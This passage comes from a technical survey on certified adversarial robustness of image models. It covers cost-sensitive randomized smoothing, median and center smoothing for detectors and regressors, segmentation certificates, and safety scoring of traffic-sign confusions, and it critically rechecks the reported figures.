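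5. Return A with the larger of the two radii, or abstain if neither is above zero.

The chance that any limit in step 4 is wrong is at most α/2 + m · α/(2m) = α, so the groupwise radius holds with probability at least 1 − α. Choosing the larger radius in step 5 lowers this guarantee to 1 − 1.5α by the same reasoning, because either radius could be wrong. When α is 0.1%, the guarantee is 99.85% instead of 99.9%.

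With 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.1%, the estimates for the school crossing sign would be about 0.12 for the standard radius and 0.47 for the groupwise radius. The standard estimate is sometimes larger because its limit on p_A is less strict. For a network trained on noisy images, this happened for 0.9% of cat images when one target class was harmful and for 22.1% when all nine were.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that estimating both probabilities also makes it possible to certify images for which no class reaches a probability of one half. Suppose the network predicts "school crossing" 45% of the time, "cycles crossing" 40% and "70 limit" 5%. Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstains, but the groupwise radius is 0.38. When two classes are this close, step 1 may pick the wrong one as A. The certificate still rules out "70 limit", because some other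 class always has a higher probability.

The same batch of noisy copies works for all target classes, so computing the new radius takes hardly any more time than computing the standard one. But every image needs a new batch, which takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) avoids sampling for each image by training a second network to predict the probabilities directly.

### Training for harmful targets

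The new radius helps even without new training. Xin and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images in the ordinary way, with σ = 0.5 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They could certify 22.3% of cat images against all nine wrong classes and 50.4% against "dog" alone.

They try to increase the radius directly during training. The radius has no useful gradient because it comes from counting labels, so they replace the counts with the network's average probabilities under noise. For each image whose radius R is between 0 and a threshold γ, they add a penalty of γ − R to the ordinary loss. For sensitive images, they use the pairwise radii and multiply each penalty by the cost of the confusion. With a higher threshold for sensitive images, the penalty applies to more of them.

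The table shows the share of sensitive images certified at a budget of 0.5. The cost-blind column gives the best result from four existing training methods. The reweighted column gives the best result from three methods that give sensitive images more weight, usually only 10% more.

| Harmful confusions | Cost-blind | Reweighted | Radius-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat → dog | 58.0% | 80.4% | 92.4% |
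| Cat → bird, deer or dog | 45.2% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
| Cat → any other class | 27.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Bird or deer → any other class | 30.2% | 43.3% | 46.8% |

The gain over cost-blind training is large, but simple reweighting achieves most of it. Overall accuracy on clean images was about 67%, slightly higher than with the cost-blind methods.

The robust costs that Xin and colleagues report for cat → dog do not match these certified shares. When the only harmful confusion has a cost of 1, robust cost should equal the share of images without a certificate. That share is 0.076 for the radius-based method and 0.496 for the ordinary network, but they report robust costs of 0.05 and 0.18. The certified shares are therefore safer to rely on.

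Smoothing also did better than Zhang and Evans's method at a smaller ℓ2 budget of 0.25. The two methods certified similar shares of cats against "dog" (93.5% with smoothing and 92.4% with the older method), but overall accuracy was 80.9% with smoothing and 61.2% with the older method. When mistaking a cat for a bird or a deer had a weight of 1 and mistaking it for a dog had a weight of 10, smoothing had a lower robust cost, at 2.39 compared with 2.78.

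The method also works on the full ImageNet benchmark. For the class "street sign", it certified 84% of images against every wrong class, compared with 70% for the best cost-blind method. Its overall accuracy was lower, at 53.4% compared with 57.1%.

Errors can also move to classes that the cost matrix does not protect. When the matrix treated every mistake on a cat as harmful, the network misclassified 11.1% of clean cat images, compared with 40.1% for a network trained without regard to costs. But it mistook 44.3% of dogs for cats, compared with 13.6%. Other mistakes on dogs became rarer, but in total the network misclassified more than half of them. The matrix put no cost on calling a dog a cat, so a network could avoid harmful mistakes by labelling ambiguous images "cat".

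When Xin and colleagues raised the weight given to the penalties from 1 to 6, the certified share of cats rose from 22% to 81%, while overall accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. They chose a weight of 3, which certified 51% of cats and gave an overall accuracy of 67%.

Even the best results cover only small changes. Beyond an ℓ2 budget of about 1.5, all the methods fail.

### Skin lesions with unequal costs

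The most realistic test was to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign using HAM10k, a collection of 10,015 images. A missed malignancy counted ten times as much as a false alarm. Recall is the share of malignant lesions that the classifier labels malignant, and precision is the share of its malignant diagnoses that are correct.

| Training | Malignant images certified | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
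|---|---|---|---|---|
| On noisy images | 11.8% | 15.0% | 51.0% | 82.9% |
| Best cost-blind method | 21.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 82.7% |
| Best reweighted method | 21.7% | 23.5% | 39.6% | 81.8% |
| Radius-based | 34.4% | 41.3% | 52.0% | 83.2% |

The radius-based method is the best of these, but it is not nearly good enough for medical use. It misses 59 of every 100 malignant lesions even without an attack. It recognises the other 41 but can certify only 34 of them. Barata and colleagues' undefended model recognised 79.5% of melanomas, although its task was different.

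The accuracy figures are misleading. Together with recall and precision, they imply that about 17% of the test images are malignant. A program that always answered "benign" would therefore be right about 83% of the time, as often as the best method in the table.

Xin and colleagues also report that an ordinary classifier had a recall of 39.3%, almost as high as their own method's, and a precision of 3.4%. These two numbers cannot both be right for the same test images, because 17% of the images were malignant. At that recall, precision would be at least about 7%, even if the classifier called every benign lesion malignant. It is therefore unclear how much smoothing raises or lowers recall on this task.

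### One sensitive class out of two

With only two classes, the one wrong class is also the runner-up, so the groupwise radius equals the standard radius. The improvement on skin lesions therefore comes entirely from training. In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) design the network to exploit the imbalance between two classes. Their method also certifies cost-sensitive robustness, at least for two classes, although Xin and colleagues call Zhang and Evans's method the only earlier one to do so.

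Spam is a typical example. Spammers want their messages to pass as normal mail and never want the reverse, so only the class "spam" needs certificates. The network computes a single score g(x) and answers "spam" if it is positive. Pfrommer and colleagues build the network so that g is convex, which means that its graph never falls below any of its tangent planes:

g(x′) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x) · (x′ − x)

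The right-hand side stays positive as long as the change is smaller than

r = g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖

where the norm of the gradient depends on the norm used for the budget (for an ℓ2 budget it is also the ℓ2 norm). If the score is 3 and the gradient has length 0.5, no change smaller than 6 can make the message pass as normal. Normal messages get no such guarantee, because a convex function can curve upwards and turn positive sooner than its tangent plane suggests. For harder tasks, the network first applies a simple fixed transformation to the input, and the formula then includes an extra factor for how much that transformation can stretch distances.

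These certificates are exact and take milliseconds to compute. On a set of malware files converted to images, one took 3 milliseconds, compared with 112 seconds for randomized smoothing. But they require a restricted network. Without the extra transformation, a convex network trained to tell cats from dogs reached only 73.4% accuracy on its training images.

A classifier can also get perfect certificates for the sensitive class by assigning every input to it. To prevent this, Pfrommer and colleagues adjust each classifier's threshold so that the classifier is equally accurate on both classes before comparing certificates. A similar adjustment would make it easier to judge Xin and colleagues' results for cats, where much of the protection may come from predicting "cat" more often.

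In the malware images, each pixel represents one byte of the file. A certificate for an ℓ1 budget of r (the sum of the sizes of the changes) therefore covers any alteration of up to r bytes. Pfrommer and colleagues do not expect this guarantee to have much immediate practical impact, because an attacker can reorder unrelated instructions, changing many bytes without affecting the program's behaviour.

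## Numbers, boxes and images as outputs

A cost matrix needs a fixed list of classes, which many models don't have. A driving model may output a steering angle, a depth estimator gives the distance to every point in a picture, and an object detector draws boxes. Almost any change to the input alters such outputs slightly, so measuring their robustness requires a tolerance δ in the units of the task, such as degrees or metres.

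Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, certify that predictions stay within a set tolerance. The tolerance is 10° for a model that estimates the rotation of a handwritten digit, and six years for one that estimates people's ages from photographs.

Subtracting one output from another sometimes gives the wrong distance. Compass headings of 179° and −179° are only 2° apart, but subtracting them gives 358°, so headings need the shorter distance around the circle. For depth, an error of 2 metres matters much more at 5 metres than at 80, so a better distance is the difference between the logarithms of the two depths. A tolerance of log 1.1 then allows the estimate to grow by 10% at any range. Both distances satisfy the triangle inequality.

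A depth map has one number for each pixel, so a distance between depth maps must also combine the errors at all the pixels. A pedestrian who disappears from the map counts as a large change if d is the largest error at any pixel, but hardly counts if d is the average error over a million pixels.

### From the mean to the median

When a model outputs numbers, the simplest replacement for the majority vote in randomized smoothing is the average output on noisy copies of the input, g(x) = E[f(x + η)]. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) uses this average and describes not having to retrain the original model as its main advantage.

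The average has a weak guarantee if all we know about the model is the range of its outputs. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, show that the bound then grows with the width of the range. If the outputs lie between l and u and their average is in the middle, a perturbation can move the average by up to

(u − l) · (Φ(ε/σ) − ½)

For a steering angle between −100° and 100° and a perturbation budget of half the noise level, the bound is 38°. It is this large because a perturbation might move the outputs for some of the noisy copies to 100°, and each of these outliers shifts the average.

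Chiang and colleagues therefore use the median. For every x′ within the budget, the median output lies between two percentiles of the noisy outputs at the original x:

lower percentile: Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile: Φ(ε/σ)

With ε = σ/2, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the noisy steering angles are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4°, both percentiles lie 2° from the median, so the smoothed angle can move by at most 2°.

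The proof turns the number into a two-class classification by checking whether the angle for a noisy copy is at most a threshold t. The argument for randomized smoothing then applies for any t. If 69% of the outputs at x are at most t, then at least half are at most t at every x′ within the budget, so the median there cannot exceed t. The same argument with the inequality reversed gives the lower limit.

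### Boxes from a detector

Chiang and colleagues developed median smoothing for object detectors, which return a list of boxes, each with a class label. They take a separate median for each of a box's four coordinates. They treat the label's number as a fifth coordinate and certify the label only if the number's upper and lower limits are equal.

The detector's list of boxes can change in length and order from one noisy copy to the next, which would mix up the coordinates of different objects. To reduce this, the procedure divides the boxes into bins by location and label, and sorts each bin by position. It also removes most of the noise from each copy before the detector runs.

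Detection research usually measures how well two boxes agree by intersection over union (IoU), the area both boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Each of the predicted box's four coordinates has a lower and an upper limit, and combining these limits gives 16 extreme boxes. A detection is certifiably correct if all 16 have an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. Because the comparison is with the true box, the certificate covers accuracy as well as stability.

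The method performed poorly on 5,000 photographs, as measured by average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. YOLOv3, a widely used detector, scored 48.66%. Smoothing lowered this to 32.04%, and the method could guarantee a score of only 4.18% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.36. Without the noise removal, the smoothed and guaranteed scores were 9.49% and 0.44%. The method also ran the detector 2,000 times per image.

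The true robustness of the smoothed detector is probably much better than 4%, because an attack reduced the share of objects it found by only 1.1%. But the attack was a fairly weak test, because it used 20 steps and estimated each gradient from only five noisy copies.

Another drawback of taking the medians separately is that the smoothed box may be one the detector never produced, because the medians of the four coordinates can come from different boxes. When the output is a single number, the median is a value the model produced.

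### Certificates from variance and gradient

A later method, α-smoothing, compromises between the mean and the median by discarding a share α of the outputs at each end and averaging the rest. Its certificate depends on how often the noisy outputs fall within an acceptable range around the original model's output. Zhang and Frank object that the deployed model is the smoothed one, so users need a guarantee about the smoothed prediction. They also argue that counting outputs as inside or outside a range loses useful information about how the function behaves.

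They go back to the plain average but measure the variance C of the noisy outputs. Among all functions with this variance, the worst one moves the average by

√C · √(exp(ε²/σ²) − 1)

In the steering example, where the standard deviation is 4° and ε = σ/2, this bound is 2.1°. Knowing the variance therefore reduces the bound from 38° to almost the value for the median, and removes the need for a limit on the range.

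Measuring how steeply the average changes improves the bound further. If G is the length of the gradient of g at x, the largest possible movement is

√(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(ε²/σ²) − 1 − ε²/σ²) + εG

If the average angle is flat at x, then G = 0 and the bound falls from 2.1° to 0.7°. If the model is exactly linear, all the variance comes from the slope, the first term vanishes, and the bound is 2.0°. Knowing the gradient can never make the bound worse, because it only rules out some of the functions that fit the variance.

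Zhang and Frank tested a version that also uses the mean and the known range of the outputs. The table gives the average certified radius on 100 images for each task, with the best noise level for each method.

| Task and tolerance | α-smoothing | Mean, variance and range | With the gradient as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of a digit, 10° | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.210 |
| Age from a face, 6 years | 0.817 | 1.651 | 2.152 |

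On faces, α-smoothing gave no certificate for 59 of the 100 images. The two methods' results are not exactly comparable, because both used a setting of 0.9, which is the required probability of an acceptable output in α-smoothing but the statistical confidence in the newer method.

The new certificates are also less certain than Cohen and colleagues' certificates for classes, because their confidence limits rely on a normal approximation that becomes accurate only with many samples. When Zhang and Frank attacked 100 rotated digits with PGD, they found violations inside the certified radius for two of them, one at 39% of the radius. They attribute this to sampling error, and two failures is within the rate they expected. The other successful attacks usually needed a perturbation two to five times the certified radius. Zhang and Frank mention steering angles as a natural use but did not test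 any.

### When the average is an impossible answer

Some predictions have several good answers with nothing sensible between them. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that may turn left across traffic or wait for an oncoming car to pass. If a model predicts each with some probability, averaging the predicted paths produces one in which the vehicle stops halfway through the turn.

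Their method first sorts the noisy outputs into clusters. It applies α-smoothing inside each cluster, then picks one of the resulting paths at random, with probability proportional to the size of its cluster. The prediction therefore remains either "turn" or "wait".

The test used 200 situations from a driving simulator. The car drove on if the model gave a probability above 95% that the other vehicle would wait, and the decision counted as risky if the other vehicle had turned. The rate of risky decisions was 2.5% with clusters, 7.5% with plain averaging and 16.5% with α-smoothing. The older methods did worse because merging the two paths often made the model falsely certain. The test included no attacks on the models, so it measures a side effect of smoothing rather than robustness.

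Smoothing can be worse than not smoothing. In a simulation of a small drone that could pass an obstacle on either side, the unsmoothed controller crashed in 36 of 100 flights. It crashed in 41 with α-smoothing, which tended to steer between the two routes and into the obstacle, and in 10 with clusters.

Figueiredo and colleagues can certify that a prediction will, with high probability, fall in one of several small regions, one for each cluster. An attacker could still change the prediction from "wait" to "turn" without violating this combined guarantee, since it covers both regions. If that change is dangerous, the relevant guarantee is the one for a single region.

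### Center smoothing

Boxes, sets and images have no order, so they have no median. Center smoothing, the method of Kumar and Goldstein, needs only a distance between outputs. The smoothed model returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs, where a ball is the set of all outputs within a fixed distance of its centre. A few outliers have no effect on this centre, and an attacker has to move a large share of the outputs to change it much.

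Let R be large enough that the ball of radius R around g(x) contains more than half of the noisy outputs at every x′ within the budget. Then g moves by at most 2R:

1. Take any x′ within the budget. By the choice of R, the ball of radius R around g(x) contains more than half of the noisy outputs at x′.
2. The ball that defines g(x′), with radius r′, contains at least half of the same outputs.
3. These shares add up to more than 1, so the two balls have some output y in common.
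4. By the triangle inequality, d(g(x), g(x′)) ≤ d(g(x), y) + d(y, g(x′)) ≤ R + r′.
5. The ball around g(x′) is the smallest that contains at least half of the outputs at x′, and the ball around g(x) also contains at least half. So r′ ≤ R, and the total is at most 2R.

Nobody has to try every x′ to find R. Smoothing limits how fast the share of outputs in a fixed ball can fall, and a ball that contains a share Φ(ε/σ) of the outputs at x keeps at least half of them at x′. (The ball must contain slightly more than this for the strict inequality in step 1.)

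The usual certificate for classes is the special case where d is 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones. If one label has more than half the votes, the smallest ball has radius 0 and contains only that label. R is 0 as long as the label's share p_A exceeds Φ(ε/σ) or, equivalently, ε is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is Cohen and colleagues' radius for two classes.

### The version that runs on a computer

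Finding the smallest ball exactly can be very hard, and a program sees only a sample of the noisy outputs. Kumar and Goldstein's practical procedure works as follows:

1. Run the model on a batch of noisy copies, usually 10,000.
2. Return the output whose median distance to the others is smallest.
3. Check on a fresh batch that a ball around this output contains about half of the new outputs, and abstain if it does not.
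4. Run the model on another batch, usually of a million copies, and measure how far each output is from the chosen one.
5. Set R to a high percentile of these distances and report 3R as the certificate.

The factor rises from 2 to 3 because the procedure picks its centre from the sampled outputs. If the best ball has radius r, all outputs in it are within 2r of each other. A ball of radius 2r around any one of them therefore covers them all, so the radius around the chosen output is at most 2r. In step 4 of the proof, the bound on r′ becomes 2R, and the total becomes 3R. Unlike taking separate medians, the procedure always returns a whole box or image that the model produced.

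The percentile in step 5 depends on the budget. Kumar and Goldstein add a margin of 0.05 to the required half, which raises the percentile from Φ(ε/σ) to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.55) + ε/σ). They also add an allowance for sampling error so that the whole certificate holds with 99% probability.

| Budget | Share with the margin | Percentile with a million distances | Percentile with 10,000 distances |
|---|---|---|---|
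| ε = σ | 87.0% | 87.1 | 88.6 |
| ε = 1.5σ | 94.8% | 95.0 | 96.4 |
| ε = 2σ | 98.3% | 98.5 | 99.95 |

When the budget is twice the noise level σ, R is nearly the largest distance in the sample. With 10,000 distances, only about five may exceed R, and for budgets above roughly 2.01σ the procedure cannot issue a certificate. Outliers can therefore determine the certificate at 2σ, even though the smoothed output ignores them. If a face detector finds no face in just 1% of the noisy copies, R takes the largest possible value and the certificate rules nothing out.

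A large budget relative to the noise can still be the better choice, because for a fixed ε it means adding less noise, which leaves the outputs less scattered. In Kumar and Goldstein's experiments, the higher ratios of ε to noise gave tighter certificates.

### Faces, generated images and reconstructions

Kumar and Goldstein certified fifty random inputs in each setting and plotted the medians. Each plotted value therefore describes a typical input, and up to half of the inputs may have weaker guarantees.

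**Face boxes.** They smoothed a ready-made face detector and ran it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They measured output distance by the Jaccard distance, 1 − IoU (intersection over union), which is a metric. The budget was set to twice the noise level, and the median certificate stayed below 0.2 for every budget from 0.1 to 0.5. For a typical photograph, the attacked box must therefore have an IoU of at least 0.8 with the clean one, which still allows a box 100 pixels wide to shift sideways by 11 pixels.

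Since the certificate is 3R, R must have been below 0.07. Almost every noisy copy of a typical photograph therefore gave a box that overlapped the chosen one by more than 93%. The detector was already very stable under noise, and these photographs usually show one large face. Chiang and colleagues had a much harder task, with many objects per picture, and required agreement with the true box.

**Generated images.** BigGAN is a network that turns a list of 128 numbers into a picture. The attacker changes these numbers slightly, and the picture should still look the same. Comparing pixels would be a poor test of this, so Kumar and Goldstein used a perceptual distance called LPIPS. It passes both pictures through another neural network and adds up the weighted squared differences between the features that this network computes:

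d(a, b) = Σ wᵢ (φᵢ(a) − φᵢ(b))²

The budgets were small, from 0.01 to 0.05, and the certified distance grew faster than in the other experiments. The smoothed pictures still looked much like the originals. The paper gives the margin for this experiment as 0.8, which must be a misprint, because no share can exceed one half by more than 0.5.

Other networks compressed small images to 256 numbers and restored them, or rebuilt images from 256 measurements. The output distance was total variation, which subtracts one image from the other and adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the result. Because this distance ignores uniform changes in brightness, a certificate does not limit how much darker the whole image can become.

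Kumar and Goldstein repeated the experiment with straight-line distance to compare center smoothing with averaging. A general bound for averaging was 19.0 for MNIST digits and 37.7 for CIFAR-10 images. The median certificates from center smoothing were smaller than these bounds at every budget they tried. Processing each input in their experiments took one to three minutes.

### The price of a poor distance

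Center smoothing also works if d satisfies only the relaxed triangle inequality with factor γ. The factor enters the proof twice, once when the procedure picks its centre and once when it joins the two balls. The certificate becomes

γ(1 + 2γ)R

The certificate is 3R for a true metric and 10R for γ = 2, the value for LPIPS, which explains why the certificates for generated images grew so fast. The German traffic-sign scores of 0, 1 and 10 require γ = 10, which makes the certificate 210R. If R is 1, the smallest harm above zero, the certificate is 210 on a scale that ends at 10, so it is useful only if R is 0.

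A tree of classes has the opposite effect. The following bound is a derivation from the proof above, not a result in Kumar and Goldstein's paper. On a tree, d(a, c) is at most the larger of d(a, b) and d(b, c), so step 4 of the proof gives

d(g(x), g(x′)) ≤ max(R, r′) ≤ R

instead of 2R. The practical version improves even more, from 3R to R. All outputs in a ball of radius r on a tree are within r of each other, so choosing the centre from the sample costs nothing.

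The photograph in the earlier example was classified as wolf 50% of the time, fox 40% and taxi 10%, so a ball of radius 1 around "wolf" contains 90% of the noisy outputs. Ignoring sampling error, R is therefore 1 for budgets up to 0.64, the same limit up to which merging the classes certified "canine". The tree bound gives the same guarantee as merging, while the general bound of 3R allows all eight labels, including "taxi".

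A distance can also satisfy every axiom and still fit the task badly. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes a landing system that draws a box around the runway and then looks for landmarks inside it. If the box cuts off part of the runway, the system loses landmarks. A box that contains the whole runway but is 25% too large has an IoU of 0.8, and so does a box that contains only 80% of the runway and nothing else, but the second box is much worse for this system.

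The runway study therefore adds another measure, the shared area divided by the area of the true box. It is 1 for the oversized box and 0.8 for the one that cuts off part of the runway. A box around the entire image would also score 1, so the study requires good scores on both measures.

### One label for every pixel

Segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel, so an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has more than a million labels. A certificate that requires all of them to stay the same fails if even one pixel's label can change.

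SegCertify, a method from 2021, applies randomized smoothing to each pixel and abstains where the result is uncertain. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* that it certifies a pixel only if the top class has a probability above a threshold τ. Every certified pixel has the same certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ). A correction for the number of tests keeps the chance of any false certificate in the image below a chosen limit.

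Anani and colleagues noticed that uncertain pixels often waver between related classes, such as car and truck. Their method gives such pixels a coarser label:

1. Run the network on a small batch of noisy images and average the class probabilities at each pixel.
2. Compare the two most probable classes. The smaller the gap between them, the coarser the level of the class tree for that pixel. A bus may become "vehicle" or "dynamic obstacle".
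3. Run the network on a new batch and count the votes at the chosen level.
4. Certify the pixel if its label passes the threshold, and abstain otherwise.

The batches must be separate because using the same votes to choose the level and to test it would invalidate the statistics. The table shows the share of pixels without a certificate on 200 images each from Cityscapes, which contains street scenes with 19 classes, and COCO-Stuff, which contains everyday scenes with 171 classes.

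| Noise σ | Certified radius | Cityscapes, SegCertify | Cityscapes, with tree | COCO-Stuff, SegCertify | COCO-Stuff, with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.22 | 14% | 10% | 28% | 18% |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 45% | 32% |

A coarse label is easier to certify but gives less information, and a label that covered every class would be certified at every pixel. Anani and colleagues therefore score a correct certificate by how specific its label is. Among 19 classes, an exact class scores 1 and a group of four classes scores 0.53. The score on Cityscapes at σ = 0.33 improves only from 0.81 to 0.83. The gain is useful mainly where a coarse answer is enough, such as whether a patch of road is drivable.

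Boundaries between objects remain the hardest part. At a lower noise level on Cityscapes, the tree method still abstained on 13.7% of pixels at boundaries, compared with 3.7% elsewhere.

### One bound for the whole image

Kumar and Goldstein suggest directly certifying the overlap between the clean and attacked segmentations. This avoids combining a million separate certificates, but they did not test it on segmentation. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) compute a bound for the whole image using a network with a known Lipschitz bound.

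The bound limits the total change in the network's scores over all pixels, so the more an attack changes the scores of one pixel, the less it can change the others. For each pixel, the method computes a radius below which that pixel's label cannot change. It sorts the pixels from smallest radius to largest and adds up their squared radii until the sum reaches ε². The number of pixels counted by then is the most whose labels any attack can change.

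Suppose every pixel has a radius of 0.01 and the budget is 0.1. Separate certificates cover none of the pixels, because the budget exceeds each radius. But changing n pixels uses at least n × 0.0001 of the squared budget, which is 0.01, so no attack can change more than 100 pixels in the image.

The same calculation gives an upper bound on the loss of accuracy, the share of an object that the network misses, or the share of pixels that differ from the clean prediction. The share of differing pixels is an output distance under the (ε, δ) definition, and a deployed system can use it because it doesn't require true labels.

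On Cityscapes with a budget of 0.1, the Lipschitz certificate guaranteed the correct label for 81.8% of pixels. SegCertify reached 83.1% on a different network, counting abstentions as errors. At a budget of 0.17, the figures were 77.3% for the Lipschitz certificate and 84.8% for SegCertify. The Lipschitz certificate took about 0.1 seconds per image and SegCertify about a minute, so only the Lipschitz certificate is fast enough for a moving car.

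These budgets are tiny. An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 is enough to change one colour value of one pixel by 10% of its range. Even so, when Massena and colleagues tested a network that marks polyps in images from inside the body, they could guarantee only that it would miss at most 61% of the polyp pixels, including those it misses without an attack.

A single number for the whole image also does not show where the errors are. If 5% of the pixels in a 1,024 by 1,024 image may change, over 52,000 can be wrong, enough to erase a pedestrian 100 pixels wide and 300 tall. Massena and colleagues' method can reduce this problem by computing the bound for a chosen set of pixels, such as those of one object. Separate certificates show the location automatically, which is their main advantage over a bound on overlap.

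*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) replaces smoothing with conformal inference, a statistical method that uses a sample of past cases to predict a range for the next one. The range is correct with a stated probability if the next case is drawn in the same way as the sample. This guarantee is useful for random disturbances, but it does not cover perturbations chosen by an attacker, because those are not drawn at random.

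### Detection, landmarks and depth since 2025

Exact verification of object detectors still works only on a small scale. *LipSSD* (2026) reports that earlier proofs about a box's worst-case overlap apply to single-object detectors and do not yet extend to large models and datasets. It tests its own detector with attacks and offers no certificate of robustness.

The detection task in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses images of 52 by 52 pixels and a much reduced version of an older detector. A result counts as robust if the detector still places at least one box on the same object with enough confidence. This criterion is suitable for checking that an object does not disappear, but it allows additional false boxes.

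Whether verification succeeds can depend on the tolerance. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies networks that locate landmarks on an object, with a joint limit on the errors of all the landmarks. In one test with small objects covering part of the background, the method verified 199 of 200 images at the loosest tolerance. At a setting one tenth as large, it verified only 10 of 97, although 86 of those 97 passed ordinary testing. Most of the failures at the tight setting therefore probably come from the approximations in the proof rather than from the network.

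Research on robust depth estimation has mostly produced tests and better training methods. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024) trains depth networks on attacked images, which took about 70 hours on one graphics processor. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (Nugent, Wu and colleagues, 2025) generates artificial scenes and changes the objects, camera, materials or lighting one at a time. Neither paper proves a limit on how much a depth estimate can change. Median smoothing could provide a limit for each pixel, but combining a million certificates would be a problem, as it is for segmentation.

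Some certificates apply to an intermediate stage of the network. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) proves a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the features of a clean image and those of an attacked one. It also gives a radius within which the similarity stays at or above 0.5, which still allows the two feature vectors to be 60° apart. If another network turns the features into a written description, the certificate alone does not determine how much the description can change.

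## Which traffic-sign confusions are dangerous

Measuring robustness by harm requires deciding how harmful each error is. In *Safety-Aware Weighted Voting for N-version Traffic Sign Recognition System*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2024) did this for traffic signs using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and decide which to fix first. They later attacked the same types of network in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*. In one test, the network with the highest robust accuracy made more dangerous errors than a slightly less accurate one.

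### Grading confusions by their effects

FMEA normally rates a failure by how likely it is, how much harm it does and how likely someone is to notice it in time. Gao and colleagues dropped the last rating because a car acts on its camera images immediately, so they calculate risk as probability times severity. Their worksheet lists eight ways sign recognition can fail, including a blocked camera and a slow computer, but they graded only one, mistaking a sign of one class for another.

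The grades run from level 0 (harmless) to level 2 (a possible serious accident). The full table for the German signs in GTSRB covers 1,806 confusions, of which 104 are at level 2:

| Confusion | At level 2 |
|---|---|
| One speed limit read as another | 41 of 56 |
| A speed limit read as "stop" or "no entry" | 16 of 16 |
| "Stop" or "no entry" read as a speed limit | 16 of 16 |
| "No entry" read as an order to go in some direction | 5 of 5 |
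| One such order read as another | 20 of 20 |
| Any confusion involving "end of 80 limit" | 6 of 84 |

The severity of confusing two speed limits sometimes depends on which one is the true sign. Reading 30 km/h as 50 is a level 2 confusion, while reading 50 as 30 is level 1. Confusing 120 with 60 is level 2 in both directions, presumably because a car that is far too slow can also cause a crash. Only 16 of the 43 signs have any level 2 confusion, so an attack on one of the other 27 cannot count as severe.

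The grades are the researchers' own judgements, and some are hard to defend. Reading "give way" as "priority road" is graded level 0, although the two signs give opposite instructions at a junction. Reading "stop" as "go straight" is also graded level 0, but reading "no entry" as "go straight" is graded level 2. Reading "stop" as "front or right" is graded level 1 in the table for ArTS, a set of Saudi signs, while reading "stop" as "go right or straight" is graded level 0 in the German table.

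*CAMRI Loss* (2022), which proposes a way to train classifiers to miss fewer signs of one important class, takes a stricter view of stop signs. It treats reading "stop" as any other sign as likely to cause an accident, because the car enters the intersection without pausing. By that standard nearly all 42 confusions of a stop sign belong at level 2, instead of the nine that are there now. (A car that reads "no entry" would presumably stop as well.)

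### From error counts to a safety score

To compare networks, Gao and colleagues give an error 0, 1 or 10 points depending on its level. If a network makes n₁ errors at level 1 and n₂ at level 2 on N test images, then

risk = (n₁ + 10 · n₂) / N

safety score = 1 / (1 + risk)

The table breaks the triangle inequality, but that does no harm here, because the score never chains two confusions together.

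A safety score of 70% does not mean that the network classifies 70% of the images safely. A network that misread every sign harmlessly would score 100%, and one that made a level 2 error on every image would score 9%, because its risk would be 10. The score always falls when the risk rises, so ranking networks by score gives the same order as ranking them by risk. The risk also depends on the mix of signs in the test set. If stop signs are rare there, misreading all of them lowers the score only slightly.

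### A more accurate network that is less safe

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* tests three image networks, AlexNet (2012), VGG16 (2014) and EfficientNetB0 (2019), against the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues and against PGD with 10 steps. The evaluation uses half of the 12,630 GTSRB test images, about 6,315.

With a budget of 0.03, the single-step attack lowered accuracy on GTSRB by at most 1.33 points, while PGD lowered it by more than 40 points, as this table shows. The level 0 counts can be calculated from the other columns.

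| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Level 0 errors | Level 1 errors | Level 2 errors | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.28% | 46.90% | 761 | 2,053 | 539 | 45.90% |
| VGG16 | 97.34% | 56.77% | 1,013 | 1,522 | 195 | 64.52% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.16% | 55.47% | 1,197 | 1,497 | 118 | 70.23% |

VGG16 has the highest robust accuracy, but EfficientNetB0 has the highest safety score. Both scores are easy to recompute:

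- VGG16: risk = (1,522 + 10 × 195) / 6,315 = 0.550, so the safety score is 1 / 1.550 = 64.5%.
- EfficientNetB0: risk = (1,497 + 10 × 118) / 6,315 = 0.424, so the safety score is 1 / 1.424 = 70.2%.

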